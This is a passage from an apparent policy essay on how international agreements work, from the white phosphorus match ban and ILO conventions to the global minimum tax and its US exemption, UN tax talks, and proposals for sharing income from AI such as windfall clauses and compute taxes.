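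The seven signatories were France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Britain declined to sign, and the following month a Labour MP asked the home secretary why, according to Hansard (1906), the record of Parliament. The government had relied on safety rules inside factories. It changed its mind within two years and gave notice of joining on 28 December 1908, according to treaty papers from the British foreign ministry, the FCDO (1909). The British law that banned the matches also let manufacturers apply for a licence to use a rival's patented substitute.

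The United States stayed out of the convention but still ended production of white phosphorus matches. Many in Congress doubted that the Constitution let them ban manufacturing inside a state, so in 1912 Congress taxed the matches instead. *Regulations Concerning White Phosphorus Matches Under Internal-Revenue Law* (United States Internal Revenue, 1913) contains the text of the law. The tax was two cents per hundred matches, which was more than the matches were worth. The Diamond Match Company had already given up its American patent on the safer compound, so its competitors could switch to it too.

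Ten countries had ratified the convention by the First World War. Another 13, including China, India and Japan, joined after a 1919 international labour conference urged them to, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924). Argentina did not join until 1936, according to *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

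Outsiders probably changed their laws partly because the substitute was cheap and the disease was horrifying, not only because of the import ban. Compliance was also easy to check, since a chemist could test a match. Support for non-workers is a much harder case because pensions alone take up a large part of most rich countries' budgets, whereas a safer match cost slightly more to make.

### Labour conventions without penalties

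The 1919 conference was the first meeting of the International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, employers and unions all vote. Its founders argued that a country with poor working conditions makes it harder for other countries to improve theirs. This race-to-the-bottom argument has been in the ILO's constitution for more than a century.

An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it. The first one, which limited industrial work to 48 hours a week, soon ran into the problem the ILO's founders had described. France ratified it on condition that Britain and Germany did too, and neither ever did. Italy and Austria also ratified conditionally.

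Convention 102, from 1952, is the ILO's main agreement on support for people who do not work. It covers nine kinds of benefit and sets a minimum for each. Unemployment benefit, for example, must replace at least 45% of a typical recipient's former earnings for at least 13 weeks in a year. An old-age pension must replace at least 40% after 30 years of contributions or work.

Governments that ratify the ILO's convention on social security can avoid many of its obligations. They have to accept only three of the nine kinds of benefit, so a country can ratify the convention and promise nothing to unemployed people. They can also require a record of contributions, which excludes someone who has never found a job. More than 60 countries have ratified the convention, but the United States, China and India have not. ILO experts review governments' reports and publish criticism, but countries that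 fall short face no penalty.

In 2012 the ILO adopted a recommendation that would cover more people. It calls for a basic income for children, for old people and for people of working age who cannot earn enough, whether or not they have paid contributions. Governments have no legal duty to follow it.

Studies give only weak evidence that ratifying ILO conventions changes much. David Strang and Patricia Chang (1993) found that industrialised countries that had ratified ILO social security standards spent more on welfare between 1960 and 1980. But governments that already plan to spend more are also more likely to ratify. Robert Flanagan (2003) concluded that countries mostly ratify standards they already meet. Bernhard Boockmann (2010) found no clear sign that the minimum working age convention had reduced child labour.

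Some evidence supports the ILO founders' fear that countries would compete by lowering labour standards. Using data for 1985 to 2002, Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati (2013) found that labour standards in one country tended to fall when they fell in others. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law. A government can therefore leave a convention in force and compete by sending out fewer inspectors.

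### Labour clauses in trade agreements

Unlike ILO conventions, trade agreements can penalise a country that breaks a labour clause by restricting its access to a market. They can also reward compliance. Under a 1999 agreement, the United States let Cambodia sell it more clothing if Cambodian factories followed labour law, and ILO inspectors checked whether they did. That incentive ended when rich countries abolished their clothing quotas in 2005.

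Penalties are hard to use. In the first labour case to reach a panel under a trade agreement, the United States accused Guatemala of failing to enforce its own labour laws. The panel found such failures, but in 2017 it ruled for Guatemala because the United States had not proved that they affected trade in the sustained way the agreement required. The ruling came nine years after American and Guatemalan unions first complained.

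The agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020 has a faster procedure that lets the United States penalise the goods of a single Mexican factory. After the first case, in 2021, workers at a General Motors plant in Silao chose an independent union, which won them an 8.5% pay rise. But a threat of tariffs isn't always necessary. South Korea ratified three basic ILO conventions in 2021 after a dispute with the EU under an agreement that had no trade penalties for breaking its labour clause.

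Labour clauses in trade agreements have some of their effect before the agreement is signed. Moonhawk Kim (2012) found that countries hoping for an agreement with the United States tended to improve labour rights beforehand. But these clauses mostly protect people who have jobs. They cover unions, forced labour, child labour, hours and safety, and hardly ever the level of pensions or unemployment benefits.

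### How the global minimum tax works

In October 2021 more than 135 governments agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million. A group has to reach 15% separately in each country where it operates, so high taxes in France don't make up for low taxes in Bermuda. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, describe how governments collect the difference when a group pays less:

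1. The country where the group earned the profit can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country does not, the parent company's country can.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can share it, according to how many of the group's staff and physical assets they have.

The global minimum tax exempts some profit to leave room for tax breaks on real business activity. After a transition period, the exempt amount is 5% of payroll plus 5% of the value of physical assets, according to Development Asia's *Adapting Investment Incentives to the Global Minimum Tax*.

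Suppose a German group has a subsidiary that earns a €100 million profit in a country that taxes profits at 5%. The subsidiary has a payroll of €20 million and buildings and equipment worth €40 million, so €3 million of its profit is exempt from the top-up. The top-up is the missing 10% on the other €97 million, or €9.7 million. The table shows who receives what, in millions of euros.

| Who applies a top-up | Low-tax country | Germany | Other countries | Group pays |
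|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| The low-tax country | 14.7 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Germany, because the low-tax country does not | 5.0 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Other countries, because neither of them does | 5.0 | 0 | 9.7 | 14.7 |

Once enough countries apply the rules, the group pays €14.7 million whatever the low-tax country decides. If that country refused to collect the top-up tax, foreign governments would collect the €9.7 million instead, and the group would save nothing. The American unemployment tax of 1935 worked in much the same way, since employers paid it whether or not their state had a scheme.

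Governments seem to respond to this incentive. Koch and colleagues found that a country was about 7.7 percentage points more likely to have adopted a domestic top-up by 2026 when the share of its ten largest foreign investors that applied the parent-country rule was 10 points higher. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect from the rules' design. The researchers found no such link for the third rule, which far fewer countries apply.

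The exemption for physical assets means countries can keep competing for AI data centres through low taxes. The owner of a data centre worth €10 billion would be exempt from the minimum tax on €500 million of profit a year, so a country with no corporate tax could still save the owner up to €75 million a year. The minimum does cover most of the profit that a company books in a low-tax country without having physical assets there.

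### The American exemption

On 5 January 2026 the countries behind the tax exempted American multinationals from much of it, as the Trump administration had demanded (Bloomberg Government, *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*, 2026). In 2025 members of Congress also proposed extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the third rule to American companies, but they dropped the idea after the other G7 governments promised an exemption.

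Under these rules, American groups no longer face top-up taxes from their parent company's country or from third countries, but they still have to pay domestic top-up taxes. *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that other countries with strong enough tax rules could get the same treatment, though only the United States had qualified so far.

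The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it combines profits from different countries. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5% and another €100 million in a country that taxes it at 25%. The group pays €30 million in foreign taxes. The American minimum tax is roughly 12.6% of €200 million, or €25.2 million, and the group can subtract 90% of its foreign taxes, or €27 million. It therefore owes no American minimum tax, and if the low-tax country has no top-up tax, the profit there is taxed at only 5%.

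That gives low-tax countries a reason to attract American groups by abolishing their domestic top-ups. City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption* points out that a domestic top-up counts under the global rules only if it treats all groups alike, so these countries can't exempt American groups alone. A country with one German and one American subsidiary like the one in the table would collect €29.4 million with a top-up and €10 million without one. At a tax rate of 5%, it would have to attract another €388 million of American profit to make up the difference. A country whose foreign companies were nearly all American would lose less revenue by abolishing its top-up.

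In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Zorka Milin and Thomas Georges of the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax havens, prefer the system to abandoning the tax altogether. That seems a fair judgement as long as low-tax countries keep their domestic top-up taxes.

### Who applies the tax and what it has raised

By 2026, 62 of the 218 jurisdictions for which Koch and colleagues had data had a domestic top-up tax, 47 had the parent-country rule and 33 had the third rule. 155 jurisdictions, including China and India, had adopted none of the three. Most of the adopters are in Europe, because an EU law requires members to apply the rules. Five small members have used an option to delay.

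The long fall in corporate tax rates has not resumed. Between 2021 and 2025, the average rate rose from 23.3% to 24.2% in OECD countries and from 13.3% to 14.6% in tax havens. Koch and colleagues warn that the minimum tax may not have caused this rise, because governments also needed money after the pandemic. Among countries with rates above 25% in 2021, however, 19 cut them over the next four years and only five raised them.

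*The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (OECD, 2024) forecast that the minimum tax would raise $155–192 billion a year. It raised an estimated $90–124 billion in 2024, its first year, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*. That was before some of the rules had taken effect and before the American exemption. A newer OECD forecast (2026), which allows for the exemption, is that the tax will increase global corporate tax revenue by 3.2–5.4% a year, compared with 6.5–8.1% in the 2024 paper.

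The first-year figure comes from *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (Hugger, O'Reilly and Contreras, 2026), which compared multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with others just below it. The larger ones began to pay a higher share of their profits in tax, and the study found no significant fall in their investment or employment. One year is too short to show whether companies will build their next factory elsewhere. Companies near the threshold may also react differently from the much larger ones that pay most corporate tax.

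Much of the money goes to countries that used to compete with low rates. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up tax in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term. The 2027 sum is about €900 per resident. Switzerland expected CHF1.5–3.5 billion a year, but Swissinfo reports that experts think this unlikely, partly because of the American exemption. Two companies account for three-quarters of the Swiss revenue identified so far.

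### From low rates to cash credits

Governments can still compete for companies by giving money back in a form that the rules treat favourably. Suppose a company earns €100 million and owes 15% tax, and its government grants it a €10 million tax credit. With an ordinary credit, the company pays €5 million, a rate of 5%. Leaving aside the exemption, a top-up tax then takes back the whole €10 million.

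A refundable credit, which the government pays in cash if the company owes too little tax to use it, counts as income instead. The company then pays €15 million in tax on €110 million of income, or 13.6%. The top-up is only €1.5 million, and the company keeps €8.5 million of the credit.

Koch and colleagues list Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore among the countries that have introduced or redesigned credits to take advantage of this. In 2025, Bermuda raised its corporate tax from zero to 15% for large multinationals and created new credits for them. The January 2026 agreement allowed more incentives tied to real activity.

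Replacing low tax rates with tax credits could help or hurt people who depend on public money. A credit tied to wages or research may bring more jobs than a low tax rate on profits that a company books in the country only on paper. But a government that collects a top-up tax and returns most of it as credits has little more to spend than before. Credits also make it easier to see how much money governments give up to compete.

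### The talks at the United Nations

The second half of the 2021 agreement would have let countries tax part of the largest multinationals' profits according to where their customers were. It needed ratification by at least 30 countries holding 600 of 999 points, which were allocated according to where the multinationals had their headquarters. The United States held 486 points and did not ratify, so the other countries could not reach 600. The minimum tax did not require this joint ratification, so governments could start applying it one by one, which is a large part of why it exists.

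Developing countries have since tried to move tax negotiations to the United Nations, in a process begun in 2022 by African governments led by Nigeria. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes a planned framework convention with two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on settling disputes. It cites an estimate that lower-income countries lose $47 billion a year to tax abuse, equal to 49% of their public health budgets.

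Negotiators have drafts of all three agreements, according to the campaign network Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) reports that they moved on to line-by-line drafting at their August session in New York but did not settle who may tax what. They are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December 2026 and aim to finish by September 2027. The countries in the OECD process have asked the OECD to plan more work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

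Eight countries voted against the terms of the UN tax talks: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The American government has said it will reject the outcome. A UN convention could still change how its members tax each other's companies, but it could not change their existing tax treaties with the United States. This limits the convention's value for taxing AI, because most leading AI companies are American.

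### Why some agreements worked better

Four features help to explain the different results.

| Agreement | Do outsiders lose by staying out? | Can others check compliance? | Do losers get anything? | Does the largest economy take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus convention | Yes, they lose match exports | Yes, by testing a match | Little, but the substitute was cheap | No, but it taxed the matches out of existence |
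| ILO Convention 102 | No | Partly, from governments' reports | Technical advice | No |
| Labour clauses in trade agreements | Yes, they may lose market access | With difficulty, except at single factories | Sometimes, through more trade | In its own agreements |
| Global minimum tax | Yes, other governments can take the revenue | Mostly, from companies' tax returns | Low-tax countries can keep the top-up | Exempt from two of the three rules |
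| Planned UN tax convention | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Poorer countries would gain revenue | No |

Five agreements are too few to show which feature matters most, and they also differed in how much they required of governments. The first feature still looks especially important, because Convention 102 lacks it and countries can ignore that convention without consequence. The phosphorus ban shows that the largest economy does not have to join an agreement if it follows the same policy for its own reasons. The United States did not do so with the minimum tax, and the other governments could keep the tax only by exempting American companies from part of it.

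### Proposals for sharing income from AI

A common minimum tax on AI companies already partly exists, because the global minimum tax covers any multinational with enough revenue. Governments could agree on a higher rate for AI profits. But the exemption for American companies would cover most of the leading AI companies, and a tax on profits raises nothing from companies that make losses.

A global basic income would be far more ambitious. Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that if AI could do all work, a basic income would have to be global. They also cite Seth Benzell and Victor Yifan Ye (2024), who warn that a country that taxed capital on its own to fund a basic income could drive the capital abroad. Paying 8.2 billion people a dollar a day would cost about $3 trillion a year, or $365 per person. The global minimum tax raised at most $15 per person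 in its first year, and each government kept what it collected.

An agreement to fund a worldwide basic income would have the wrong incentives. The countries that have to contribute are those where AI companies and their owners pay tax, most importantly the United States. They would gain by staying out, whereas poor countries, which do not have to contribute, would lose money by staying out. The scheme would therefore depend on generosity, or on poorer countries offering something valuable in return, such as minerals, electricity or access to their markets.

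Compliance with a tax on computing would be easier to check, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. Without a common rate, however, companies could build data centres in countries that don't charge the tax. The EU has a similar problem with carbon prices, and since 2026 it has applied a charge to imports such as steel to make up for lower carbon prices abroad. Governments could charge imported AI services in the same way, but identifying which data centre processed a request is harder than weighing a shipment of steel.

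Proposals that base contributions on sales need less cooperation between countries. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Garman (2025) in which large companies would transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would divide the income equally among residents. To stop companies from leaving, the contribution could depend on how much they sell in the country. If the full contribution were 10% of a company's shares and a country accounted for 4% of the company's sales, that country's fund would receive 0.4% of the company's shares.

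Countries would have little reason to undercut each other, and those that stayed out would forgo the income. But like other destination-based taxes, the plan might not get money to the places where people had lost work, and it might lead the United States to threaten tariffs.

AI companies could also commit to sharing their profits before they know which of them will win. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that companies sign contracts to give away part of any enormous future profits. In one example, a company would give 1% of the part of its profits that falls between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and a much higher share of any profits above that. If world output is $120 trillion, a company with $500 billion in profit would give $3.8 billion, or less than 50 cents per person worldwide.

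Companies might accept such a clause now, because promising money that may never arrive is easier than giving up money already earned. However, companies that refused to sign would face no penalty, and one that signed could book its profits in an affiliate outside the contract unless the contract prevented this.

### Money that governments can spend on anything

The global minimum tax protects revenue, but its rules do not require any government to spend the money on people who do not work. The ILO's Convention 102 sets minimum benefits but gives other countries no way to penalise a government that ignores them. A treaty that protected non-workers directly would need a minimum benefit and a penalty for falling below it, and none of the agreements described here has both.

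Governments can use the new revenue to continue competing for companies. In 2025 voters in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt, home to the drug companies Roche and Novartis, approved a fund of CHF150–500 million a year to keep businesses there after the minimum tax raised their tax bills. Most of the money will pay for companies' research.
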